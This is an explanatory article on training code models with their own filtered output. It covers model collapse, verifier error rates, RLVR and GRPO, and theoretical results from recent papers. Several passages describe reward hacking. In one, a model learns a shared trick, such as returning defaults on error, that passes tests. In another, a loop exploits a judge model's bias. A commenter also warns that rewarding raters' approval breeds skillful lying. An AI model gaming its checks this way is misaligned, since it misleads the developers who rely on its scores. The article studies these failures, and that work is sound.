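# Training models on their own code under a quality score: when it improves them and when it fails

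## The question and the terms it needs

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on output that it or an earlier version of it produced. It appeals to developers of large language models, which learn to write text and source code from very large collections of both, because a model produces new material far more cheaply than people do. But a model that learns only from its own output tends to get worse. Source code is the main test case for a way around this problem because a computer can check whether a program works by running it, which it can't do with an essay.

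In one round of self-training on code, a model might write 100 programs for a set of programming problems, of which a check accepts 40. The developer trains the model on those 40, discards the other 60 and starts again with the updated model. Repeated rounds form a self-training loop. The procedure that accepts or rejects programs is the verifier, and its verdict is the quality signal. The verifier can be a test suite, which runs each program and compares the results with known answers; a static analyzer, which inspects source code for faults, complexity or duplication without running it; a judge model, which is a language model that grades outputs; or a human reviewer. The question is whether the model writes better programs after the tenth round than it did before the first, and in what respect they are better.

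### Collapse, and why selection might reverse it

Without the check, training a model on its own output is likely to make it worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. A finite sample never reproduces the full range of what a model has learned. Rare cases appear too seldom or not at all, and the next model cannot learn what is missing from its training data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a study of the loop in code models, describes the damage as a drift away from the true distribution and the permanent loss of low-frequency events. In code, such an event might be an unusual algorithm that is right for only a few problems. The term model collapse covers both the loss of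 accuracy and the loss of variety in a model trained over several rounds on model-generated data.

It is less clear how severe collapse is in practice. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that the severity depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in more realistic training. The amount of human data in the training mix also matters. According to the survey of earlier work in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, training on purely synthetic data leads to collapse, while enough real data can stabilize the process.

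Selection is a different remedy that works by adding information. The model wrote the 40 accepted programs, but the tests contain the right answers, which the model's samples do not. A model that solves a problem in two out of five attempts can already produce a solution and lacks only a way to tell it from the three failures. The tests provide that, and training on the accepted attempts makes the model produce similar ones more often.

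*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) shows the effect in a small experiment. The researchers trained a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on arithmetic problems, then used it to generate training data for a second model. Without verification, the second model did worse than the first, even with 10 million generated samples, 50 times the size of the original training set. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tested imperfect verifiers, on a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random and 1 means never being wrong. The second model began to beat the first at around 0.6, so even quite a poor verifier can help. However, arithmetic is a very favorable case, because every problem has a known answer against which to measure error.

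Tests for real programs cover only some of the inputs a program will meet, so they misjudge some programs. Suppose that 35 of the 100 programs are correct, and that the 40 accepted ones include 32 of these. The other 8 accepted programs are false positives (bad outputs that the verifier accepts), and the 3 correct programs that were rejected are false negatives (good outputs that it rejects). Even with these errors, filtering raises the share of correct programs from 35% in the raw output to 80% in the training set. What the 8 false positives have in common matters more than their number. The error is random if they are unrelated slips that the tests happened to miss, and the model can learn little from it. It is systematic if all 8 share a trick, such as returning a default value whenever something goes wrong. The model then learns the trick and produces it more often in the next round,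 and the tests accept it again. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model earns a high score without doing what the designers of the score wanted to measure.

### Three uses of a score

A developer can use the same score to filter training data, to reward outputs during training, or to choose among outputs after training. Evidence about one method may not apply to the others.

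Filtering, the loop described above, keeps or discards each output and trains the model to imitate all the kept outputs equally.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses no separate training set. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and a training step raises the probability of the accepted attempts. A common version first subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If 40 of 100 attempts are accepted, the average is 0.4, so each accepted program has a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and each rejected one has a weight of 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which makes it less likely in future. Filtering is equivalent to giving accepted programs a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0, so the model learns nothing directly from its failures. RLVR also draws new attempts after each update, and a run may contain thousands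 of updates, so anything the check rewards by mistake can be reinforced many times.

A developer who only filters training data by a score may still be optimizing the model for whatever that score favors. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* cites work from 2024 in which repeated retraining on data curated by a reward model (a model that scores outputs by how much people would like them) implicitly optimized for those preferences.

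Best-of-n involves no training. When a user asks for one output, the system samples n, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. If each sample is independently correct with probability 0.4 and the check is perfect, five samples include at least one correct program with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The model's pass@1, the share of problems it solves with a single sampled program, is still 40%, so every request needs the extra computation. The two training methods aim to raise pass@1.

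### Correct code and good code

So far "better" has meant "passes more tests". People also want code to be secure against attack, efficient in its use of time and memory, and maintainable, meaning easy for people to understand and change. A program can pass every test and still do badly on all three. A test score is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

faul_sname, in *faul_sname's Shortform*, a running page of short posts by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, argued that they had diverged already. The post dates from about spring 2025, to judge by the models it treats as the best of the day, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. Its claim is that models had become worse at clean, idiomatic, well-organized code as they became better at code that works. It sets two Python functions side by side, both meant to find the distance from every point in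 a network to the nearest of several starting points. The first, in the manner of the original GPT-4, takes fourteen lines and is easy to follow. It also crashes, because its last line refers to a variable that nothing in the function defines. The second, in the manner of the newer models, runs to about fifty lines. It checks for empty inputs, duplicate starting points and out-of-range values, and it contains a branch for the discovery of a shorter path to a point already visited, which this method of search makes impossible. Both functions are the poster's imitations of a style rather than recorded outputs, so they illustrate the claim and do not prove it.

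The post attributes this to training incentives. The older model was trained on human-written code and then tuned to please human raters. The newer models were trained to produce code that worked on the first try. This training heavily penalizes an elegant program with a bug, but penalizes a redundant check lightly, if at all.

Programmers were still making the same complaint in 2026. *The Coming Loop* (2026) calls model-written code too defensive, too complex and too local in its reasoning, and reports very little improvement. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, let OpenAI's model Astra manage its own work for 35 hours on a variant of the Python language. The run used about 4 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and produced nothing of value. Ronacher had similar problems with Astra in ordinary programming, and suspects that training greatly rewards success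 on long tasks and neglects other things. *LLMs and almost good code* is milder, estimating that the best models make easy changes perhaps 10% more complicated than necessary. These are all individual programmers' impressions, and the 10% estimate comes from a single change in one work project.

*The Art of Shipping Slopware* argues that code should suit language models because they now read and review it better than people do. It treats hidden context as the main problem, and considers verbose code good if its purpose is clear from a few neighboring lines. *The Coming Loop* counts nearly the same trait as a fault. The evidence for what models find readable is weak, since it comes from asking a model, but the disagreement shows that maintainability depends on who maintains the code. The definition above assumes that people do.

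Benchmarks, the standard problem sets on which developers compare models, show the same split. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues note in a 2026 post on self-improving agents that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does better on DeepSWE, which rewrites its tasks so that models cannot have memorized them. Anthropic's Claude does better on FrontierCode, which measures whether a project could merge the code, not just whether the code passes its tests.

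### The dispute

The replies to faul_sname are mostly about how hard the clutter would be to fix. Further down the thread, the same user argued more optimistically that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward, ought to work because language models already give code reviews that catch many of these faults. The user added that the training pipelines would be finicky to build but would need no new technique, and that companies would build them once good code became worth more to them than benchmark scores.

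Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, asked who grades the graders and gave a fairly hopeful answer. Helm-Burger argued that developers should improve graders that reward clutter, and blamed the trouble so far on companies racing each other and skimping on quality control. Helm-Burger distinguished this from two harder problems. In one, no human can judge the task. In the other, the goal itself is wrong, for example when raters reward a model for pleasing them and punish it only for lies they notice. A more efficient reward process then produces a more skillful liar. Much of the dispute is about whether cluttered code is one of the easier problems that better graders can fix. A grader that penalizes visible clutter might teach a model to write clean code, or to write code in which the clutter is harder to see.

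OpenAI has built something close to the grader that the optimists had in mind, a code reviewer trained as part of gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, giving the reviewer access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code improved both its recall (the share of real faults it finds) and its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified). For everyday use, OpenAI ranks precision above recall because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. This makes sense for an assistant but would be riskier in a filter for training data, where each fault the reviewer misses is a false positive that the next model learns from.

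One commenter in the thread wondered whether mathematical proofs of correctness could replace fallible graders, since a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof) is very hard to fool. The commenter also noted that somebody still has to write down what the program should do, and for most real systems there may be no short way to say it. Another commenter blamed messy code on training tasks that never require models to maintain what they wrote, and expected cleaner code once the tasks do.

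Garrett Baker worried about later generations of models. Public code written in the cluttered style will make up a growing share of the data on which future models are first trained. Those models may then reproduce the style as the way a chat model is supposed to write, even before any reward is applied. If so, a fault that developers could once have corrected by changing a reward would persist without a reward that encourages it. The one compensation Baker saw is that examples of working but ugly code are now easy to collect, and developers can train models to avoid them.

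### Three answers

One answer is that a good quality signal is enough. In *Do newer coding models end up training on the AI slop*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter calls the theory of model collapse "complete nonsense", arguing that all decent laboratories feed quality signals into training, but offers no measurements. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* argues more carefully that many aspects of code quality are verifiable, so training should be able to improve them, although no benchmark of code quality is yet as widely accepted as SWE-bench (a set of real software problems with tests) is for measuring whether code works.

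A more cautious answer is that a signal's benefit is limited by the information it contains. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering improves the model in the short term, but that the model eventually converges on the knowledge built into the verifier. A biased verifier therefore moves the model away from the truth. The analysis assumes that a single true model exists, though according to the paper there may be none for natural language.

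Iacob and colleagues report a similar limit in practice. In the coding systems they build on, an agent edits its own program, runs a test suite and keeps the version that passes more tests. This changes the agent's software rather than the underlying model's weights, so it is only an analogy for self-training. When they kept the evaluation fixed during a long search, progress stalled because the candidates all looked about equally good. They therefore periodically replace the evaluator with a better one, chosen by comparing candidate evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers. On coding tasks, they added a learned reviewer to the tests and reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. They credit the reviewer with catching poor maintainability, but the gain they report is in tests passed. They also acknowledge that the evaluation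 is still tied to what the fixed examples can measure, so their method raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

The most pessimistic answer is that any fixed score fails under enough optimization. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. On this view, the model keeps raising its score by exploiting the verifier's systematic errors while real quality falls. Judge models do have such errors. Iacob and colleagues found that language-model reviewers of scientific papers accepted machine-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, and a loop that rewarded acceptance would likely drift toward exploiting that bias. They reduced the bias by rewarding each new reviewer for catching machine-written papers that the previous one had accepted, which works only because the score changes.

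The score alone cannot show which of the three answers is right, since it may rise under all of them. Telling them apart requires an independent measure, one not used to select or reward the outputs, such as a blind review by programmers or a set of tests that the developer kept out of training. If a good signal is enough, the independent measure should keep rising along with the score. If the signal helps only up to the limit of the information it contains, the independent measure should rise and then level off. If every fixed score eventually fails, the independent measure should start to fall while the score is still rising.

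## Theory of retraining on filtered output

Theorists study self-training loops on models far simpler than a language model so that they can calculate exactly what each round does.

### Collapse without a filter

The simplest case is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). In each round, a program draws M samples from the current curve, fits a new curve to them and discards the old one. It fits by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The fitted mean is the average of the samples, x̄, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from x̄.

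This fit is slightly too narrow. If the current curve has mean μ and variance σ², then

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right is Mσ² on average. The second is σ² on average, because the average of M samples has a variance of σ²/M. Dividing the difference by M gives the new curve an expected variance of (1 − 1/M)σ². Each round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after n rounds it is (1 − 1/M)ⁿ of the original. With 100 samples per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). Using more samples only slows the loss. With 1,000 per round, the variance falls to about 37% after 1,000 rounds.

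Most runs keep less variance than this average. Chance errors in the variance multiply from round to round, so a few runs that keep much more variance pull the average up, while the median run keeps only about 13%. The textbook correction, dividing by M − 1 instead of M, stops the average from shrinking, but the median still falls to about 36%. The loss is greatest far from the mean. In a curve with 37% of its original variance, the share of samples more than two original standard deviations from the mean drops from about 4.6% to 0.1%.

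Research on this effect in generative models goes back to Shumailov and colleagues, whose loops also replaced old data with new. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that the error stays bounded when the loop keeps the real data and adds each synthetic batch to it.

The Gaussian shows why in the simple case where the variance stays fixed and the program estimates only the mean. When each batch replaces the last, every round adds a new error with variance σ²/M, so the total after n rounds is nσ²/M. When the program keeps every batch, batch k is only 1/k of the pool when it is added, so its error moves the mean by 1/k as much and adds σ²/(Mk²) to the variance. However long the loop runs, the total stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times σ²/M, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6. After 100 rounds, the error variance is 100σ²/M with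 replacement and less than 1.64σ²/M with accumulation.

As *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* points out, a round of retraining without a verifier leaves the estimate unchanged on average and adds noise. Accumulating data across rounds controls the noise and keeps the error bounded, but it does not move the estimate closer to the truth.

### When correct examples outnumber wrong ones

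A filter can supply that pull, because the examples it keeps differ on average from the full set the model wrote. *Beyond Model Collapse* works out how good the filter has to be in a classification task. The data are points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in a high-dimensional space, and the task is to tell which cloud a point belongs to. A generator labels the points and gets a fraction p of them wrong. A verifier then independently keeps each correctly labeled point with probability φ and each wrongly labeled point with probability ψ. A new linear classifier trains on the points that remain.

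The theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data. It defines a breakdown point,

p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

With unlimited data, the new classifier agrees with the best possible one 100% of the time if the generator's error rate p is below p*, and 0% of the time if p is above p*. The filtered data contain correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ, so correct labels are in the majority exactly when p is below p*. Random noise averages out, and the classifier learns whichever label is in the majority. Because there are only two labels, a classifier trained on mostly wrong labels learns the opposite of the correct label every time.

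The test suite from the earlier example accepted 32 of 35 correct programs and 8 of 65 faulty ones. That makes φ about 0.91, ψ about 0.12 and p* about 0.88. The model's error rate, 65%, is well under this limit but above 50%, the breakdown point without a filter. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to programs because they can be wrong in many ways, so faulty programs rarely teach the model one consistent error unless their mistakes share a pattern. It does explain why even a fairly poor verifier helped in the arithmetic experiment, because a filter only has to accept good outputs at a sufficiently higher rate than bad ones.

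With limited data, the switch is less abrupt, and adding data doesn't always help. In simulations, training on data selected by a perfect verifier worked as well as training on clean data at every sample size. A weak verifier, whose boundary was 15 degrees off the true one, gave its best results with about 10,000 selected examples and did worse with more, which the researchers describe as surprising. A likely explanation is that a small sample is too noisy for the new model to learn the exact shape of the verifier's mistakes, so it learns only the broad pattern, which is mostly right, while with a large sample it learns the mistakes too. A developer therefore can't count on more filtered data to make up for a weak filter.

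### Where repeated filtering ends

The classification theorem covers a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* follows the loop over many, in linear regression, where a model predicts a number y from a weighted sum of inputs x and has to learn the weights. The true weights are θ*. The verifier has its own idea of them, θc, which the paper calls its knowledge center, and a tolerance r. It accepts a generated example if

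|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc,

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input and σc is an allowance for noise. In words, it accepts answers close to the one it would have given. The developer sees only the verdicts, never θc itself.

In one round, this filter discards samples far from the verifier's estimate, which cancels part of the random error in the first model, but it also introduces a bias if θc differs from θ*. The round improves the model when the reduction in random error outweighs the bias, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and enough accepted samples. In this formula, extra samples within a round always reduce the error, but only down to a floor that depends on the verifier and the original real data. The regression theory therefore explains diminishing returns but not the outright decline in the simulations with a weak classifier.

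Over many rounds, the verifier's bias determines where the model ends up. Each round shrinks the model's distance from the verifier's center, θc, by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise, which fades if the number of accepted samples keeps growing. Suppose the true value is 10, the center is 10.5, the model starts at 9, and each round halves its distance from the center. The model moves to 9.75, then 10.13, then 10.31, and eventually settles at 10.5. Its error falls from 1 to 0.25 and then to 0.13, but afterwards rises to 0.5. A developer who stopped after two rounds would have a better model than one who continued. If the center were 11.5, the same loop would improve the model briefly but leave it worse than it began.

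With a perfect verifier, where θc equals θ*, repeated retraining brings the model to the true parameter. One round isn't enough, however many samples it uses, because the filter can only select from the current model's samples, which cluster around that model's errors.

The paper tested the theory on a generator of handwritten digits that started from only 500 real images. A second network, the verifier, rated how real each generated image looked, and each round kept the top 10% of images for each digit. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.17 after 40 rounds on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000. The loop had recovered much of the information in those images through the verifier. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, progress stopped early or reversed.

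### How strict the filter should be

In that analysis, a stricter filter speeds up convergence but doesn't change what the model converges to. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) also study linear regression, but they vary the strictness of the filter and the randomness of the generated answers. Their verifier compares each generated answer with the true one and accepts it if the two are within a distance δ. Even with this perfect verifier, they find that a stricter filter isn't always better.

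A filter can help correct an error only if the generator sometimes produces the right answer by chance. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, the model usually answers 12, and the filter accepts answers within 0.5 of the correct one. If the generated answers have a standard deviation of 2, about 12% of them fall between 9.5 and 10.5, and training on these moves the model toward 10. If the standard deviation is 0.1, almost none are accepted. The accepted examples then come almost entirely from questions the model already answered correctly, so training on them changes little. An intermediate amount of randomness works best, because too much adds noise to the accepted answers and leaves fewer of them.

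Sheen and Zhou compare this randomness to sampling temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary between attempts. Likewise, if a model fails a coding problem on every attempt, even a flawless test suite leaves nothing from that problem to train on.

The randomness of the generated output also affects how quickly repeated rounds reduce the error inherited from the original model. When the tolerance δ is small enough compared with σ̃, the standard deviation of the generated noise, and enough samples pass the filter, each round leaves at most (2/9)(δ/σ̃)⁴ of the inherited squared error, apart from a small, lasting amount of sampling error. When δ is large compared with σ̃, the filter rejects too few samples to improve the model much, and the number of rounds needed to cut the original error by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as (δ/σ̃)². A tolerance ten times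 σ̃ therefore implies on the order of 100 rounds.

A strict filter has another drawback when retraining updates only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computation. The errors in the frozen parameters remain and disturb every accepted example, and a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to average out the disturbance. As the filter tightens, the model's error first falls and then rises, so an intermediate tolerance works best.

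The pattern was similar on real data. Sheen and Zhou trained a simple model to predict how similar people would judge two sentences to be, on a scale from 0 to 5, then retrained it on generated scores that fell within a set tolerance of the human ones. Of 11 tolerances between about 0.04 and 3.8, an intermediate one gave the lowest error, even when they retrained all the parameters. They note that noise in the human scores may have contributed to this result. When they held the number of accepted examples constant, a tight tolerance with a moderate amount of randomness gave the lowest error. This suggests that much of the harm from a strict filter comes from having fewer examples to train on, so a developer who can generate more examples can use a stricter filter.

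### What a perfect score cannot add

A language model may have thousands of acceptable answers to a question, where a regression model has only one right answer, and a loop can lose most of them while its score rises. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop based on image generators that offer a user several pictures, of which the user keeps one. It assumes that the user sees K outputs and picks one with a probability proportional to eʳ, where r is the output's reward, or score. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of the picks.

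They prove that the average of eʳ rises in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × Var(eʳ)/e^r*,

where Var(eʳ) is the variance of eʳ across the model's outputs and r* is the highest reward that the first model could reach. The gain thus depends on how much the outputs differ in score. As rounds go by, the average approaches its maximum, the variance goes to zero and progress stops.

When K is large, each round multiplies the probability of an output by eʳ, where r is its score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a tenth of a model's outputs score 1 and the rest score 0.5. The odds of a high-scoring output grow by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, per round, and after ten rounds high scorers make up 94% of the model's outputs. The other outputs gradually disappear even if they are only slightly worse or are written in a style that scores lower than it should. Ferbach and colleagues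 show that t rounds of this have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model to maximize a score based on people's choices) with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty has strength 1/t, so it weakens with each round.

The loop ends with the first model's own distribution, restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. Retraining can make a rare good program common. But even with a perfect score, no number of rounds will produce a program that the first model had zero probability of writing, because zero multiplied by any reward is still zero.

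With unlimited samples, as the theorem assumes, outputs that tie for the highest score keep their original proportions. All correct programs tie under a pass-or-fail test, so filtering would preserve their variety. But in a real loop each batch is finite, and an unusual solution can disappear by chance, just as the edges of the Gaussian do. The test doesn't prevent this, because it gives common and unusual correct solutions the same score.

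The theorem also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and learns the filtered one exactly. Neither is true of a neural network, so training on easy problems might improve it on hard ones and let it write programs that its predecessor could not. Theory of this kind can't establish or rule out such a gain.

Ferbach and colleagues tested their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, a generator made 50,000 images and the filter kept 2,500. When the reward favored images that looked like airplanes, the generator came to produce almost only airplanes over ten rounds. Another reward favored any image that a classifier could identify with confidence, whatever the class. The class frequencies still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

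Mixing real images into every round kept the classes roughly balanced, and the average reward rose before leveling off. The theory also guarantees that such a mixture stays close to the real data if filtered images make up less than 1/K of it, where K is the number of images the user chooses among (less than a quarter for four images). *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, however, that a limited amount of real data failed to protect a generator when an attacker had tampered with the choices. Preferences may also change in response to the model's output. In the theory of *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the two evolve together, and preferences may drift while the output's variety collapses.

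### A model as its own judge

All these verifiers use information that the generator doesn't have. Letting the model judge its own work would take far fewer resources, but whether this can succeed depends on the generation-verification gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines and measures this gap as the average quality of a model's outputs after filtering or reweighting by the verifier's scores, minus their average quality before. If a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and 50% of the answers it accepts are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. The paper also divides the gap by the room left for improvement, here 60 points, because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point.

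Retraining improves a model only if its answers vary in quality, its judgments favor the better ones, and the retrained model reproduces the quality of the filtered answers. The improvement in one round is then at least the difference in average quality between the filtered and unfiltered answers, minus any quality lost in retraining.

A model that can produce a correct answer may still be unable to identify it. *Beyond Model Collapse* gives an example from its network for matrix arithmetic. The network's single best guess was correct, to within 1%, for 20.2% of problems. When the network listed 50 candidates, at least one was correct for 60.4% of problems, so a perfect outside verifier would have tripled its accuracy. Selecting from the 50 by the network's own probability estimates gave a correct answer for only 19.2% of problems, slightly below the accuracy of its single best guess.

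Song and colleagues measured the gap in open language models from 2023 and 2024 on two sets of mathematics problems, with 128 answers per problem. In the smallest models and in Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every self-checking method, even though these models solved a fair number of the problems. In larger models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the gap was positive and, relative to the room for improvement, grew with pretraining compute. When one model checked another's answers, the gap increased with the checker's ability and decreased with the ability of the model that wrote the answers.

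The gain didn't last. The gap fell to zero within a handful of rounds, at the same rate in large and small models, and the answers became less varied. The other theories predict this result. The model's own judgment serves as the knowledge center, and once its answers satisfy that judgment, the filter has nothing left to select. The researchers also examined cases where a retrained model did better than the filtered answers it had learned from. In their experiments, this extra gain came only from superficial changes, such as putting answers in the format the benchmark required, though in principle it could also come from practice on easy problems improving the model's reasoning on hard ones.

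Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that training a model to match its own output is not an improvement step. If the new model matches the old one perfectly, nothing has changed. Sampling or filtering can change the model, but the change could be helpful, neutral or harmful, and nothing inside the loop determines which. When the same family of models supplies the proposals, targets and judgments, a rising score may only reflect greater self-consistency.

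Zenil and colleagues rest part of their case on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a model's only source of information about the world is its training data, processing its output can't increase the information it holds about the world. This is compatible with the gains that Song and colleagues measured against known correct answers because, as Zenil and colleagues accept, a system with limited computing power doesn't use all the information it has, and a different procedure can make more of it usable. Self-checking is such a procedure. A model may have learned enough to recognize a wrong step without using that knowledge when it writes, and retraining on checked answers teaches it to do so. Song and colleagues found how soon this unused knowledge ran out in the models they tested.

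The two sides therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Zenil and colleagues ask for a criterion that does more than restate the model's current preferences, and they list experiments, proof checkers and executable specifications (computer-testable descriptions of what a program should do) among the possible sources. They don't claim that every self-training loop collapses or that people have to remain in the loop. They also describe two systems from leading developers, Fable and Astra, as no longer purely statistical language models.

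The outside input also doesn't have to remain a fixed share of the training data. In their simplest model, if outside data make up a fraction α of a round's training mix, the trained model's original error is multiplied by 1 − α in that round. Whether the error shrinks toward zero depends on whether the sum of these fractions grows without limit. With fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it does, and only 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, even though the last round uses just 1% outside data. With fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it doesn't, and the error never falls below half its original size.

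By this standard, a test suite that people wrote for a programming problem is outside input, so the objection does not apply to a loop that filters by it. Tests that the model writes for its own programs are only partly outside input. Running them shows what the code does, but the expected results come from the model. The same misreading of the problem can therefore appear in both the program and the tests, and an incorrect program can pass them all.

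## Theory of a filter that makes mistakes

Two rates describe how often a verifier errs. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. They are the φ and ψ of the classification theorem, about 0.91 and 0.12 for the test suite in the earlier example. Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, is the difference between them:

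J = TPR − FPR.

Here J is about 0.79. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. J is 0 if the verifier accepts correct and wrong output at the same rate, as a coin toss would, and negative if it accepts wrong output at a higher rate.

In a loop that only filters, the speed of improvement depends on the ratio of the filter's true positive rate (TPR) to its false positive rate (FPR). Suppose each new model reproduces the accepted programs exactly. Each round keeps a fraction TPR of the correct programs and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds of correct code (the correct share divided by the wrong share) by TPR/FPR. The odds rise whenever J (TPR minus FPR) is above zero, but two filters with the same J can improve a model at very different speeds. With a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0, J is 0.3 and a single round leaves only correct programs. With a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.7, J is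 also 0.3, but a round takes a model from 30% correct to only 38%. If a developer can generate plenty of programs, rejecting correct ones does little harm, while accepting wrong ones does much more.

### How rewards become a learning signal

The version of RLVR described earlier weights each attempt by its reward minus the average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, also divides by the standard deviation. In a group of programs written for one problem, a program with reward r gets a weight called its advantage,

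A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. In the earlier example, with 40 of 100 attempts accepted, the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49, so the weights of 0.6 and −0.4 become 1.22 and −0.82.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. If one program in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65. That helps if the program is the model's first correct solution to a hard problem. But if all eight programs are wrong and a weak test passes one of them, that program also gets an advantage of 2.65. A perfect verifier would have rejected all eight and left the model unchanged.

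When every program in a group passes, or every program fails, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with a model that had to explain access-control decisions. The simplest verifier checked the decision and ignored the reasons. The model nearly always got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal, and its reasons did not improve. A test suite would likewise give the model no signal for improving code that works but is badly written. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of research on verifier errors, notes that groups with equal rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. One variant of GRPO discards these groups, which saves effort but does not show the model which of the answers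 in them are better.

### Random errors

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the program is correct, and not on what kind of program it is. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to group-based training. A correct program earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR, so correct programs earn J more on average. After division by the standard deviation σ, the gap between their average advantages is J/σ. In the simplest version of the model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

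dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, however small J is. If J is zero, nothing changes on average. If J is below zero, correct answers die out.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change how fast a model learns but not the eventual outcome, as long as J stays positive. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with an error-free filter, though the errors also change σ, which makes this only a rough guide. With no false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but random false negatives slow this to 1/t. Total training time must then grow tenfold to cut the share of wrong answers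 to a tenth, compared with about threefold without false negatives. The slowdown occurs because random rejections of correct programs keep σ large. Without them, σ shrinks when nearly every attempt passes, which magnifies the effect of the few remaining failures.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, by randomly flipping a test suite's verdicts. The model's pass@1 on held-out problems started at about 12.8%. After 1,410 steps, it reached 20.8% with no flips and 18.6% with a J of 0.7. With a J of 0 it ended at 13.4%, almost where it began, and with a J of −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. These results support the claim about direction. They are weaker evidence about the final level, because the runs ended too early to show whether training with flipped verdicts would catch up with training without them.

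The type of error mattered too. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. At the start of these runs, 13% of programs were correct, which makes σ about 0.19 with the false negatives and 0.44 with the false positives, so the equation predicts faster learning with the false negatives. The 1/t² result might suggest the opposite order, but it applies only once wrong answers are rare.

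The full model allows for several correct solutions to a problem, and it predicts a loss of variety even with a perfect verifier. The solution that the trained model already writes most often crowds out the others, because it appears in more groups and training reinforces it more often. Pass-or-fail filtering doesn't have this effect and loses correct solutions only through the sampling accidents described earlier.

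Random errors can do more than slow learning in two further cases. First, developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model. Training then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty. Random errors lower J, which weakens the effect of the reward, so they reduce final accuracy as well as speed. Second, J can differ between problems, and the equation describes only one problem at a time. Suppose half the problems have perfect tests and the other half have tests that accept everything. The average J is 0.5, but the model learns to solve the first half and gets no guidance on the second, unless practice on one problem carries over to another. If J were 0.5 on every problem, the model would in theory learn to solve them all.

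### One kind of wrong program that always passes

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones by whether the filter's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) change during training. Random errors leave them constant. Systematic errors depend on the problem and the output, so the rates shift as the model learns to trigger or avoid those errors.

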